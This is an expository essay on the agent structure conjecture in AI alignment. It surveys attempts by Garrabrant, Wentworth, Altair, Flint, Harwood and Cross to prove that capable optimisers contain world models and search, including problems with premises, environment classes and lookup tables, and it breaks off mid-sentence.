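# Technical obstacles to a general proof that capable optimisers have agent-like structure

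## What the conjecture says and what a proof would have to contain

The agent structure conjecture is the informal claim that systems that behave like capable agents very probably have agent-like structure inside. A system behaves like an agent when it reliably steers its environment towards a small set of outcomes across many circumstances, as a good chess program steers game after game towards a win against new opponents. Agent-like structure consists of a world model (a part that represents how the environment works and is used to predict it), a search or planning process, and a representation of goals. The claim comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that looks for mathematical definitions of words like "agent" and "optimisation". Nobody has proved or refuted it, and researchers have not agreed on a formal statement to prove.

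Proving or refuting the conjecture would be useful, because engineers can score a machine-learning system on its outputs but can say much less about what goes on inside it. *Agent structure problem*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, explains that if the conjecture is mostly true, an observer could bound how agentic a system is from its external behaviour alone. If it is mostly false, some systems can perform reliably well across a wide range of environments without being agents. Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous, because it thinks the danger comes from agent structure.

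### Garrabrant's question and Wentworth's statement

In August 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, in the oldest post listed in the *Agent-Structure Problem* index on the discussion forum LessWrong. He admitted that he did not know what either term should mean, and suggested working backwards by looking for definitions that make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original question. Truth alone is not enough, because if we define agent-like behaviour as the behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, the implication holds but we learn nothing from it.

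Garrabrant's longer version also allows the architecture to be outside the system. Under this version, a program that behaves like an agent must have agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. A giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible history of observations, is therefore not a direct counterexample, since perhaps only an agent could have compiled it. Later versions require the structure to be inside the system, which makes the claim more useful to someone inspecting a system but also much easier to challenge.

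John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) explains a two-line version of the conjecture that Thomas Kwa drew up for a prize. The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their state space, the set of all configurations those parts could be in. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as model size or optimisation power grows. The word "robustly" was a late addition. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that without it simple heuristics could satisfy the premise in a sheltered environment, and Wentworth replied that he had intended that condition all along.

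Wentworth defines a search process as something that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not use what he calls brute-force search, which lists possible actions and checks each one. A world model takes in observations, updates itself, and answers queries from the search process, although Wentworth leaves open what those queries look like. The goal probably refers to things inside the world model, much as a person's goal of visiting a friend refers to that person's idea of the friend.

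Both parts have to be modules. The goal going in and the plan coming out should form a Markov blanket around the search process, meaning a set of variables that carries all the statistical dependence between the search and the rest of the system. In Wentworth's account, noise such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the world model doesn't break the blanket, as long as it brings in no information.

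Ruthenis gave a two-step argument for the conjecture in the same discussion. First, to control something far away, a system must control the causal path that leads there and offset whatever else acts on the target, and both tasks require predicting the world's effects in advance. Second, the system must counter disturbances it has never met, with limited memory and computing power, which seems to require some general-purpose way of extracting solutions from a model. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair reached a similar idea by starting from optimisation. A process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds seems to have to build a model of which world it is in and act on that model. He then asked, "How can we prove this?"

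The argument is plausible, but its first step depends on Ruthenis's definition of a world model as any internal process that lets the system predict and counteract the world. The conclusion about world models follows almost immediately from this definition. It is also much weaker than Wentworth's, because a process spread through the whole system would satisfy it without forming a separate part with an interface.

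### Why behaviour does not settle structure

Suppose two clerks each receive the same shuffled pile of exam papers and put it in alphabetical order. One goes through the pile repeatedly, swapping neighbouring papers that are in the wrong order. The other picks one paper, splits the rest into a heap of names before it and a heap of names after it, and does the same with each heap. Both return identical piles, so someone who sees only the piles going in and out cannot tell which clerk did the work, however many piles they see.

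The two procedures are bubblesort and quicksort, and Dovetail uses them in *Behavior versus structure* to distinguish functions from algorithms. A function, in the mathematical sense, is a set of input-output pairs. An algorithm also specifies how to get the output from the input, and every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, as the two clerks do.

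The premise of the agent structure conjecture concerns what a system brings about, and its conclusion concerns the system's algorithm. As the clerks show, facts of the first kind do not in general imply facts of the second, so any proof has to find something special about agents or use information beyond behaviour. For the clerks, speed would be an obvious candidate for that information, because the second clerk finishes a large pile much sooner.

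### Selection theorems

Wentworth (2021) had already named this kind of inference in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model, or competition for profit. The theorem need not mention selection. It may instead state a property of the best-performing systems, or of most of them, on the assumption that the selection process will find such systems.

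Wentworth wants these theorems to establish an agent's "type signature". By this he means what the agent's high-level components are and what data structures can represent them, what passes between the components and between them and the environment, and how this abstract description corresponds to the physical or low-level system that implements the agent.

His worked example is the family of coherence theorems. These show that any strategy which no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Their answer to the question about components is a utility function and a probability distribution, and their answer to the question about interfaces is bets going in and actions coming out. They do not adequately answer the third question, because they link the utility function to the machinery only through behavioural equivalence. The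 agent acts as if it consulted a utility function, but the theorems do not imply that it contains one. Wentworth does not think that either their assumptions or their type signature are right for real agents.

Classical control theory shows that an optimal controller can work from a belief about the hidden state of the world, but not that a good controller must. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses this gap with quantitative selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. It proves that, for certain families of prediction tasks, an agent with low average regret (the shortfall from the best possible performance) must have predictive internal state and, where it cannot observe everything, memory that resembles belief. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) had earlier proved a related result for fully observed environments. Both papers concern the world model,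 and neither gives a matching theorem for the search process or the stored goal.

### Altair's two coupled machines

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) is the fullest attempt to state the whole conjecture mathematically. It grew out of an AI Safety Camp project in early 2024, in which Altair led a team of six who worked a few hours a week. The project was too short for the team to find a theorem, and the post aims to make the problem concrete.

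Altair starts from two machines that take turns. One is the environment. The other is the policy, a deliberately neutral word for any system that receives observations and returns actions, whether or not it is an agent. The environment has a set of states S, and the policy has a set of internal states M, its memory. Observations and actions both come from the alphabet B = {0, 1}, so each is a single bit. Four functions run the whole arrangement:

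- Φ_env : S × B → S updates the environment's state when an action arrives.
- obs : S → B extracts from that state the bit that the policy sees.
- Φ_π : M × B → M updates the policy's memory when an observation arrives.
- act : M → B extracts from the memory the policy's next action.

If the environment is in state s and the policy's memory is in state m, one full cycle takes the environment to

s_next = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s)))).

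The policy first receives a bit, then updates its memory and acts, and the environment changes. The distinction between s and obs(s) matters because performance depends on the true state of the environment, while the policy receives only the observation. Altair notes that the policy and the environment have symmetrical roles, so nothing in the mathematics yet makes either one the agent. He also concedes that the policy is outside its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. He sets that case aside as substantially harder.

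A single environment would be too weak a test, so Altair uses a class of environments, ENV, representing the worlds the policy might face. They all share the state set S, so that performance can be compared across them. The class has to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, and a policy succeeded by reaching the exit, then following the left-hand wall would always work, and nobody would call that rule an agent. There is also a class of policies, POL, which should include utility maximisers, rough approximations to them, lookup tables, and the kinds of algorithm found in trained models that nobody yet understands.

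Running every policy in every environment produces a collection of trajectories, each of them a sequence of environment states. A function perf(π, t) condenses the collection for policy π up to time t into one real number. Altair then keeps only the policies that score at least r and whose description length, the number of symbols needed to write them down, is at most n:

POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }.

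The length cap is mainly meant to exclude lookup tables, whose length grows exponentially with time. It cannot be too low, because no very short program performs well in a varied class of environments. Altair therefore requires n to be at least the length of some policy that really is an agent.

The performance threshold r also needs adjusting. A policy that emits one bit per step can produce only 2^t different action sequences by time t, so only finitely many scores are possible, and no policy could meet a high enough r at a fixed t. Altair replaces r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance.

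### The bound he hopes for

The last ingredient is a function struct, which assigns each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. Ideal agents score 1. Lookup tables perhaps score 0, and Altair presumes that most policies score close to 0 as well. He can then write down the result he would like to have. There should be a function ϵ such that every policy π in POL(t, δ, n) satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ϵ(t, δ, n).

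The inequality gives a lower bound on a system's agent structure, calculated from how long the system has run, how far it fell short of ideal performance and how long its description is. It is trivially true if ϵ is always 1, since the lower bound is then 0. The interesting claim is that ϵ shrinks towards 0 as the running time grows and the performance approaches the ideal. (The post's formula sends δ to infinity together with t, but δ is a shortfall and has to go to 0. The infinity looks like a leftover from the threshold r, where higher was better.) Altair allows that only a weaker version may hold, with t or δ fixed while the other changes, or that some policies may reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure.

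Wentworth's conclusion is probabilistic, so a few exceptions would not refute it, but it has no definite meaning without a probability distribution over systems. A proof of Altair's bound would have to cover every policy that passes the filter. The bound needs no distribution over policies, but a single badly structured policy that passes would refute it for a given ϵ.

In a language with a finite alphabet, the full limit for each fixed n amounts to the claim that a long enough run and a small enough shortfall leave only complete agents. This is because only finitely many policies have a length of n or less, so struct takes finitely many values among them. Once ϵ drops below the gap between 1 and the next highest value, every survivor must score exactly 1. But much of Altair's interest is in a larger class of structures that resemble utility maximisation, depart from the ideal, and still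 perform robustly well. If their shortfall never vanishes, the filter eventually removes them, and the limit gives no information about them. A good value of ϵ at a shortfall above zero would help with these structures.

### Why this is not yet a conjecture

Altair says plainly that his sketch is not yet a conjecture. A conjecture needs a mathematical statement that is either true or false, and the sketch lacks one because most of its objects have only a type, meaning that their inputs and outputs are specified but the objects themselves are not defined.

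| Object | Type | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ENV | a family of functions S × B → B | which environments belong to it |
| POL | a family of functions M × B → B | which policies belong to it, and in what form |
| perf | policy and time → real number | how to score trajectories and combine them across environments |
| len | policy → natural number | the language in which to write policies down |
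| struct | policy → number from 0 to 1 | everything between the ideal agent and the lookup table |
| ϵ | time, shortfall and length → number | the function itself, which a proof would have to find |

Some of these gaps look easier to close than others. For perf, Altair's most natural candidate is expected utility, which requires a utility function on S and a probability measure on ENV. The measure cannot be uniform if the class is infinite, so he would give simpler environments more weight. Using expected utility would not assume the conclusion, since a policy can score well on it without maximising it or obeying the axioms of rational choice. He suspects that a ranking of states alone might be enough, but does not know when it yields a usable ranking of collections of trajectories.

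POL is harder to specify because its members are written as functions, and a function determines outputs but not how they are computed. The memory M adds some detail, since two policies can give the same outputs while passing through different memory states. But it doesn't show how a policy computes its next memory state, which is where a planner would differ from a lookup table. The members of POL therefore have to be programs, circuits or something similar, and the choice affects both len and struct. Altair recognises the need for a definition of policies that includes structure, but leaves it for later.

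Altair also leaves open what form the theorem might take. The alternatives he lists include the modest claim that policies which do better than average have some positive amount of agent structure, and the strict claim that only a policy with agent structure performs optimally. Another possibility is that agent structure is formally undecidable. The alternative closest to existing theorems is that well-performing policies contain a model of their particular environment. Work has since continued on cases of this scope. In early 2026, *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* listed a talk by Winter Cross, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", and one by Santiago Cifuentes on extending the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues to non-deterministic agents and partly observable worlds.

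### The parts of a proof

A proof needs a premise that specifies which systems are capable optimisers. This premise is hard to write because one loose enough to cover real systems tends to include things that are plainly not agents, while a stricter one may not describe any real system.

A proof needs a filter that removes policies which perform well for uninteresting reasons. Every behaviour has many implementations, so a filter that excludes lookup tables may still let through other policies without a world model, a search process or a goal.

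A proof needs a test for structure, which struct is meant to provide. No one has a definition that can be used to identify a world model or a search process inside an arbitrary program, and computability theory limits what any general test of this kind could do.

A proof also needs an argument from passing the filter to passing the test. Performance depends only on behaviour, so the argument has to use some further fact about a policy, such as its length, its running time or how common it is among policies that perform equally well. It then has to show that this fact favours all three parts of an agent.

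## Stating the premise: which systems count as capable optimisers, and in which environments

A premise for the conjecture has to cover people, chess programs and other capable optimisers, and exclude things that merely have large, predictable effects. Researchers have no accepted formal definition that does this. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* reports that people tend to think they know an optimising system when they see one, but have struggled to say exactly what it is.

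Wentworth's premise partly specifies which systems count by requiring that the target they optimise be "far-away". He models the world as a network of variables, one part of which is the system. A target is far away when several nested Markov blankets separate it from the system, so that any influence has to pass through each in turn. This requirement doesn't exclude a black hole, but it does exclude a rock, which keeps its own state much as it was but has little effect on the rest of the room.

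### Things that steer the world without planning

A black hole pulls distant matter into a tiny region, but as the commenter Shmi pointed out under Wentworth's post, it is mostly vacuum, so it has no place for a world model or a search process. The most promising way to exclude such cases from the premise is Thane Ruthenis's robustness amendment, which requires the system to be steering against powerful opposing influences, or to be capable of finding ways to do so. His example was a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool it.

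A black hole fails this test because the test includes disturbances to matter it hasn't yet captured. A large enough sideways push will make an incoming asteroid miss, and the black hole does nothing to bring it back. But once the asteroid has crossed the horizon, no push will get it out, so the black hole would count as perfectly robust if we disturbed only captured matter.

Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* had already taken disturbances into account. His optimising systems move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, even if something interferes on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it still rolls to the bottom after being knocked about, but a barrier on the slope would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier.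 Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree, with the ball near the low end of the scale and the robot further up. A theorem would then need either a somewhat arbitrary cut-off or a conclusion that also comes in degrees, like Altair's struct.

Flint gave the next few cases himself but warned that they were naive and did not really rule out the conjecture. One was a nuclear bomb, which very reliably turns distant objects into wreckage. Flint doubted that wreckage was a small part of the state space, and Eigil Rischel replied that "high entropy" basically means a large part of it. Adam Jermyn objected instead that a bomb succeeds by brute force, because almost nothing withstands that much energy, and suggested that perhaps the theorem should require actions that are specific to the starting situation. This condition excludes the bomb, which does the same thing wherever it goes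 off, but an ordinary thermostat satisfies it, so it could only supplement robustness.

Rischel's answer relies on a measure of how large a set of states is, and that measure can be manipulated. Adding k dummy bits to the description of any system's state, with a rule that resets them all to zero after one step, multiplies the number of possible starting states by 2^k but leaves the number of final states unchanged. By this measure, the system has become an enormously powerful optimiser. To prevent this, the premise has to fix the description of the state space before anyone looks at the system.

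A pathogen might steer a whole population into coughing. Jermyn replied that a pathogen that doesn't evolve isn't robust, because immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. If it does evolve, the example becomes a case of natural selection, which is harder.

Flint also imagined finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, writing a program that uses it to take over computers across the internet, and setting his own machine to run it 24 hours later. From the outside, the machine seems to be carrying out the takeover, but it has neither a world model nor a planner. Jermyn answered that the attack works only until someone patches the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another. Rischel argued that almost none of the states a computer could start in contain such a program, and that the only way to make one likely is to include the programmer, who does have a world model.

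Flint replied that almost no arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms contain a programmer either. The exploit is also much simpler than a person, so it is more likely to arise by chance.

This reply is a serious problem for any version of the conjecture that bases its "very likely" on a count of all possible systems. Suppose that something which takes b bits to specify arises by chance with probability 2^−b and, for illustration, that the exploit takes a million bits and a person takes a trillion. Among chance-formed things that take over the internet, exploits would then outnumber people by a factor of 2 raised to almost a trillion. A system that met the premise would therefore be very unlikely to have agent structure. Rischel's condition works if we instead use the probabilities of a world like ours, where programmers come before exploits, but the condition then becomes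 a claim about how the machine got its program.

Robustness avoids this problem, because a patched exploit fails however likely it was to arise. But a machine with a thousand prepared exploits will survive more patches than a machine with one, so requiring more robustness makes a non-agent larger without obviously turning it into an agent.

Wentworth told Flint that he would not be surprised if a counterexample showed that the problem description had missed something, rather than that the claim was basically false. He allows solutions to add conditions, and accepts that judging whether a condition is too restrictive is subjective. Discussing modularity in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, he says that a theorem built on the wrong concept tends to need overly restrictive preconditions and to deliver weak conclusions. If each awkward case adds another condition to the premise, that may be a sign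 that the concept is wrong.

### Search that happened before the system existed

Flint's hardest case was an animal species that spreads from its place of origin and changes the environments it colonises. He suggested treating the generations that went through natural selection as the system, and the individual animals as something like missiles it sends out. This system is slow but looks fairly robust. Jermyn found the case confusing. Natural selection has a sort of world model, in that DNA is adapted to the world, and a sort of very short-sighted planning process. He thought that needing these caveats might mean "world model" and "planning process" are the wrong concepts.

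Flint made the difficulty clearer with an example in which a central computer sends out robots that follow simple policies without any planning. Each day it picks the robots that collected the most of some resource and deploys more like them. If this arrangement has a world model and a planning process, they are spread through the computer, the robots and the world. Now suppose the computer also collects video from the robots, trains a predictor of what a given robot policy would achieve, and searches for policies that the predictor rates highly. This version plainly has a world model and a search process, but they were added to make the same optimisation faster. A premise that requires only eventual success would cover both versions, so it would have to limit the time allowed to separate them.

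The digger wasp Sphex is the usual example of search that finished long ago. She paralyses a cricket, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again, up to forty times in the popular version. In the discussion of Garrabrant's question, a commenter asked whether the wasp is no agent at all or part of an extended agent that did its searching through ancestral wasps and their surroundings. Garrabrant replied that he wanted agent-like architecture to be general enough to include evolution, but that evolution alone might not get much further than Sphex behaviour.

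The anecdote is less reliable than this discussion assumed. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp. But in another colony of the same species, Fabre found that the wasps eventually caught on and dragged the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. Later observers also found that many wasps stop repeating themselves. The online essay *The Road to Wanting* raises the possibility that the wasps that failed were fairly flexible thinkers with a glitch in one specific circumstance.

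A tree is a better example. According to *The ground of optimization*, a tree cut off at the base of its trunk can sprout a new trunk and grow towards full size again, and no existing machine recovers from comparable damage. Yet the tree doesn't have one part that optimises and another that is optimised. Flint rejects the answer that natural selection is the real optimiser, because although it may explain how the tree came to exist, it doesn't drive this particular tree's growth.

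Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture covers such cases with a clause that also counts agent-like architecture in a system's causal history. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning about consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). He considers a giant lookup table that reproduces everything a human would say, and asks where such an improbable object came from. If someone calculated the table from a description of a human brain, the brain explains the conversation. If someone picked it out of a bin of every possible table, whatever did the picking explains it. If a philosopher stipulates that it came out of the bin by luck, the improbability comes from the stipulation. Yudkowsky concedes that a table really drawn by pure chance would not, in his opinion, be conscious. The same exception would apply to agency, so Garrabrant's clause could at best hold with high probability.

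More seriously, the causal-history clause can make the conclusion trivial. Every human artefact has a person in its causal history, and every organism has natural selection. If both count as agent-like, the conclusion is true of bottle caps as well as chess programs, whatever the premise says. Defining "world model" and "search" too broadly has the same effect. A comment on Garrabrant's question observed that a world model might be anything that carries information about the world, and search any process that yields information about outcomes. The implication would then be more or less guaranteed, because getting a specific outcome requires information about that outcome. To be worth proving, the causal-history version needs narrower definitions of both terms, and these may exclude evolution again.

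### Choosing the environments

"Robustly" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the circumstances in which performance must hold up. In Altair's setting, these circumstances are the environments in the class ENV.

Altair's maze example shows how a class of environments can be too simple to require agent-like structure. In a maze without loops, all the walls join up, so a policy that follows the left-hand wall always reaches the exit without using any information about where it is. If we add loops, some walls become islands, and a wall-following policy that starts beside an island may circle it forever. A policy that remembers which junctions it has visited can still get out, and that memory is a rudimentary map. Varying the environments seems to push policies towards the structure that the conjecture predicts, at least in this case.

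If the class of environments is too varied, all policies perform equally well on average, so selecting for performance does not favour agent-like structure. No-free-lunch theorems are general results of this kind. For example, suppose a task has t rounds, and in each round one of two actions is correct and the policy is then told which. Let the class contain all 2^t possible sequences of correct actions, with equal weight. Whatever a policy has seen before a given round, the correct action is 0 in half of the environments consistent with those observations and 1 in the other half. Every deterministic policy therefore averages t/2 correct actions, and a flawless planner does no better than a policy that always outputs 0.

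This would refute Altair's bound for that class, because the policy that always outputs 0 achieves the best possible average, t/2, is about as short as a policy can be, and has no agent structure. Wentworth would not find this persuasive. He compares disproofs of this kind with "proving" that learning is impossible because a very general class of functions takes exponentially many data points to learn. The real world is not an arbitrary function, and he sets a higher bar for disproofs than for proofs, so for him a disproof must still hold when we restrict the environment to realistic kinds of structure.

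Wentworth gives several requirements for a realistic setting:

- The environment must have hidden state. A Markov decision process, the standard model in which the agent sees the whole current state, would not do. The theorem of Richens and colleagues on world models assumes full observation, so it does not meet this requirement.
- The environment must be allowed exponentially many states. A mere 300 on-off switches have about 2 × 10^90 joint settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system could keep a separate entry for each.
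- The framework must also be able to describe neural networks and living organisms without an exponential blow-up of its own.
- A disproof must still work in a world with regularities such as a causal structure in space and time, a finite speed for information, and physical laws that are the same at all places and times.

He doesn't ask for a neat treatment of quantum mechanics, or of anything else that is not central to everyday human life.

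The regularities matter because a policy can exploit them. If the laws are the same everywhere, what a system learns in one place helps it in another. If information travels at a finite speed, the system can ignore distant events until their effects arrive. But Wentworth offers these regularities as examples, which don't define ENV. Someone still has to find a class rich enough that every wall-following rule fails and regular enough that planning helps.

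One way to get both is to keep a very broad class of environments but weight them unequally. In the game with t rounds, giving more weight to sequences with short descriptions would reward a policy that detects patterns. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, puts a probability distribution over all computable environments. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all of them, but it is not computable, which makes it an awkward standard for *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Altair asks there for a distribution that an agent could reasonably anticipate, and calls incomputable distributions somewhat unfair.

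### Scoring performance

The premise also needs to specify a target. Wentworth's wording allows any small part of the state space, so one could object that every system was optimising for exactly the outcome it produced. *Defining optimization* lists this objection among its difficult cases. Dovetail doesn't regard it as a serious challenge, but does expect a good definition to deal with it.

Altair's most natural candidate measure, expected utility, fixes the utility function in advance, so a capable system with other goals looks incompetent. A brilliant chess player who is trying to lose would score near the bottom if the measure counted wins. This doesn't undermine a theorem that high scorers are agents, but the theorem would not apply to that player. Altair also notes that a policy can score well on one utility function while trying to increase a different but sufficiently similar one.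 A high score therefore doesn't establish exactly which goal the policy represents, if any.

Altair's other option, using only a ranking of states, can leave two policies impossible to compare. Suppose one policy reaches the best state in half of the environments and the worst state in the other half, while a second policy always reaches a state in between. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the first policy averages 0.5, so it scores lower than the second if the middle state is worth 0.6 and higher if it is worth 0.4. A ranking is enough for some comparisons. Altair suggests as an axiom that a policy should score lower if every state it passes through is worse than every state the other passes through, but few pairs of policies will meet this condition.

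The difficulty of the measure also affects the theorem. A policy might get a perfect score on an easy measure just by choosing its first few actions correctly. If the measure is very hard, perhaps only the most agentic policies could score well, which makes the theorem more plausible but leaves fewer systems for it to cover. Altair suggests that Wentworth's "far-away" could be used to adjust the difficulty, by measuring more and more distant parts of the environment. This would require a definition of distance for each environment, because a bare set of states does not include one.

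### Systems that are part of their environment

Even a good class and a good measure would leave out most of the systems that motivate the conjecture, because the usual setting places the policy outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use two characters to contrast this setting with one where the agent is part of its world. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy plays real life. She is smaller than her environment and is made of the same kind of material. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she can reason about and change herself.

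Altair's policies are like Alexei in that the environment can change their memory only by sending them observations, and no action or accident can rewrite the rule a policy follows. The policy also takes exactly one turn per cycle, and the environment waits however much computation that turn requires. Slowness therefore does not affect a policy's performance in the usual setting, though it can matter in a physical one. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Flint remarked that if he ran a very general modelling and planning algorithm on his computer, with real sensors and motors attached, it would do little of interest because it would be too slow and unreflective.

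Embeddedness also makes the premise harder to state. To measure a policy across ENV, we run the same policy in many environments, which is easy when the policy and the environment are separate systems. But Emmy is part of one particular world, and it is unclear what would count as putting the same Emmy into a world with different physics. Robustness becomes ambiguous too, because a disturbance can now affect the system as well as its target. Flint's robot makes the ball's arrival at the bottom of the valley much more robust to obstacles, but it also adds a new way to fail, since flipping a single bit in the robot's code might disable the robot or make it carry the ball uphill.

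Altair leaves all this aside partly because he wants to understand what an agent is, rather than describe an ideal one. Flint drops the boundary between optimiser and target and asks only whether the whole closed system tends toward a small set of configurations. This definition easily covers embedded systems. But the conjecture is about what is inside the optimiser, so stating its conclusion would require drawing the boundary again, which Flint argues is impossible for a tree.

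## Excluding lookup tables, and what then follows for finite automata

Even if researchers agreed on a class of environments and a way to score performance, a high score would not rule out a lookup table. Any deterministic policy that runs for a fixed number of steps can be written out as a table, because its action at each step depends only on the observations so far. A system that reads its actions off this table will behave exactly like the original for those steps. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project on agent structure, calls such a table "the rolled out version of any agent".

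These tables get very large. If each observation is one bit, there are 2 possible histories after one step, 4 after two, and 2^t after t steps. A table that covers 50 steps needs a row for every history of every length up to 50, which makes

2 + 4 + … + 2^50 = 2^51 − 2 ≈ 2.25 × 10^15 rows.

The table takes up about 280 terabytes, or a shelf of large hard disks, if each action is one bit and the rows are in a fixed order, so that the histories need no storage. A table for 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10^30 rows, far more than any storage could hold. With richer observations, the table grows even faster. *GAZP vs. GLUT* describes a table of every conversation of twenty ten-word remarks drawn from a vocabulary of 850 words. There are 850^200 such conversations, or about 10^586.

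But the table needs rows only for histories that can occur. In a class of a thousand deterministic environments, a given policy produces one history per environment, so 50,000 rows are enough for 50 steps. The exponential growth therefore depends on the environments being varied enough to produce most of the possible histories.

### Limiting the length

Altair's main filter is a cap on description length. At one bit per row, a table covering every history fits under a million-bit cap for 18 steps but exceeds it at 19. Raising the cap to a trillion bits allows only 20 more steps.

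The length cap must still be high enough to allow at least one agent. Nobody knows how long the shortest agent is, and the longer it is, the more policies of other kinds the cap also allows. A policy could use half of the permitted length for a simple rule and the other half for a table of exceptions that corrects the rule's worst mistakes.

Compression also complicates the calculation, because a table with repetitive entries takes up much less space than its row count suggests. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood, a member of Altair's team, works out how far a table can be compressed. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of every input-output pair and searches the list for a match. The entries may be encoded, provided the program can decode them.

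Suppose the table has m entries, half of them inputs and half outputs. The i-th distinct string appears n_i times and has a codeword of l_i bits, so the whole table takes up Σ n_i l_i bits. The codewords can't all be short. For a program to tell where one ends and the next begins, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1. Minimising the total under this constraint gives l_i = log₂(m/n_i), so common strings get short codewords, and the smallest possible table has length

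L_min = Σ n_i log₂(m/n_i).

This is m times the entropy of the entries, which measures how unpredictable a randomly chosen entry is. The decoder and the search routine take up more space, so L_min is a lower bound on the program's length.

Harwood's example is a black box that contains a million-bit program and seems to append a thousand zeros to any string. If all the strings in the test are different, every n_i is 1 and L_min is m log₂ m, which reaches a million at about 63,000 entries. After roughly 31,500 correct answers, the program is too short to be a table. It might still be computing a different function that agrees with the expected one on every test so far.

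The bound depends on the table storing its inputs. Programmers often leave them out and use the input as a position in a list of outputs. Suppose the inputs are all the strings of 20 bits, and the output is a single bit that is 0 half of the time. Harwood's formula requires 23 bits per input, about 24 million in total, but a plain list of outputs requires 1 bit per input, about a million. Policies are close to this case, because they have few possible actions and their histories can be numbered in order. An examiner would then need many more tests than the formula implies. The list still grows with the number of tests, so the argument holds unless the outputs are regular enough to compress well as a whole. In that case, the decompressor is doing most of what we would call computing the function.

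Harwood describes his result as a very weak selection theorem. It combines an assumption about a program's internals (its length) with good behaviour on many inputs to show that the program lacks one particular structure.

### What passes the length filter

A program that isn't a table may still be very simple. One task in *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* is to add two numbers of up to ten digits each. A cap on program length would exclude a lookup table for this task, which would need 10^20 entries, but any sensible cap would allow a short program that adds digit by digit.

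In another of the post's examples, the environment's state is a number. One of two buttons raises it, and the policy must find out which. A policy that brings the number to the same value from any starting point, whichever button raises it, steers its environment in the sense of the conjecture. Given a reasonable limit on its size, it must remember what each button does. But once it has this one bit of information, it can press whichever button moves the number towards the target, without any planning.

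A reader of Harwood's post objected that "table or algorithm" is almost never as important for predicting what a black box will do as which algorithm it is, and that almost all real programs are a mixture. Harwood agreed that his post doesn't cover finer distinctions, but defended the one he had drawn. He argued that two AI systems might both act optimally in some environment, one by calculating and the other from a table, and that this difference would help us predict what they do with unfamiliar inputs. He also discussed a mixed program that squares the last digit of a number by extracting the digit and looking it up in a table of ten squares. He counted this as really computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and is right for every input.

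Harwood's distinction is real, but the objection is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use his result to prove the agent structure conjecture. This is because his program for squaring the last digit isn't a lookup table and has none of the parts of an agent.

Another reader described a program that can check an answer but has no method for finding one, so it tries every candidate until one passes. The program is short because it is little more than the check and a loop, but it may have to try 2^50, or about 10^15, candidates to find a 50-bit answer. A cap on program length doesn't exclude it, and neither does a performance threshold in Altair's setting, where the environment waits for as long as the policy needs.

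Brute-force programs may not count against the conjecture, since one that tries every sequence of actions in a simulator and keeps the sequence with the best result has crude versions of all three parts. But a short program could run an agent on all 2.25 × 10^15 histories, store the resulting actions, erase the agent's code, and from then on only look up what to do. Its description is barely longer than the agent's, so it passes a cap that leaves a little slack, yet it is a lookup table whenever it acts. The cap limits only the length of a policy's description, and what the policy contains while it runs can be very different from that description. Limits on running time and memory would exclude programs like these, but they would also add conditions to the premise.

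### Making the table run out

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests Altair's other filter, requiring policies to be robust. This filter needs no language for writing policies down. A lookup table performs well only in situations its rows cover, so for any given table there may be a larger class of environments in which it fails. A system with agent structure may keep performing well there, because it may be able to generalise.

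A large enough lookup table can handle environments chosen before it is built, but larger environments can exhaust a table that is already fixed. A robustness filter therefore has to keep the policy the same while the environments grow.

Winter Cross, a mathematician who does agent foundations research with Dovetail, turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026). She uses an infinite sequence of environments, E_1, E_2, E_3 and so on. Each is a finite controlled Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them under each action, and no built-in reward. She adapts this setting from the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues. Each environment keeps all the states and transitions of the one before it and adds a layer of new states around them, so a run that starts in a smaller environment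 never leaves it.

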